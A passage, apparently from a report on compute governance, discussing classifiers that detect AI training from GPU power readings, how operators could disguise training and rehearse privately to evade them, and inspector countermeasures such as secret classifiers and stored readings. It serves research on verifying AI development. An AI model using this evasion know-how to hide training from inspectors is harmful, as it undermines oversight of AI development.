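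The order in which the evader and defender adapt also matters. In each of Rahman and Tajdari's rounds, the new disguises had some success against the existing classifier, and the defender recovered after receiving labeled examples. A real operator would not provide those examples, and could rehearse privately on its own GPUs until a copy of the published classifier stopped recognizing the training. Rahman and Tajdari gave the evader this kind of access to the classifier in only one round, and acknowledge that more rounds are needed to learn whether such an evader can always win. They also did not test disguises built with custom GPU programs, which would give an operator finer control.

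The inspector could respond by keeping the classifier secret, paying a separate team to invent disguises, and storing old readings. Power readings take up little space, as the year of data from Summit's BMCs shows. If the team later discovered the disguise an operator had used, the inspector could refit the classifier and apply it to the stored readings. An operator would therefore have to fool future classifiers as well as the current one. This advantage is plausible, but no published study has measured it.
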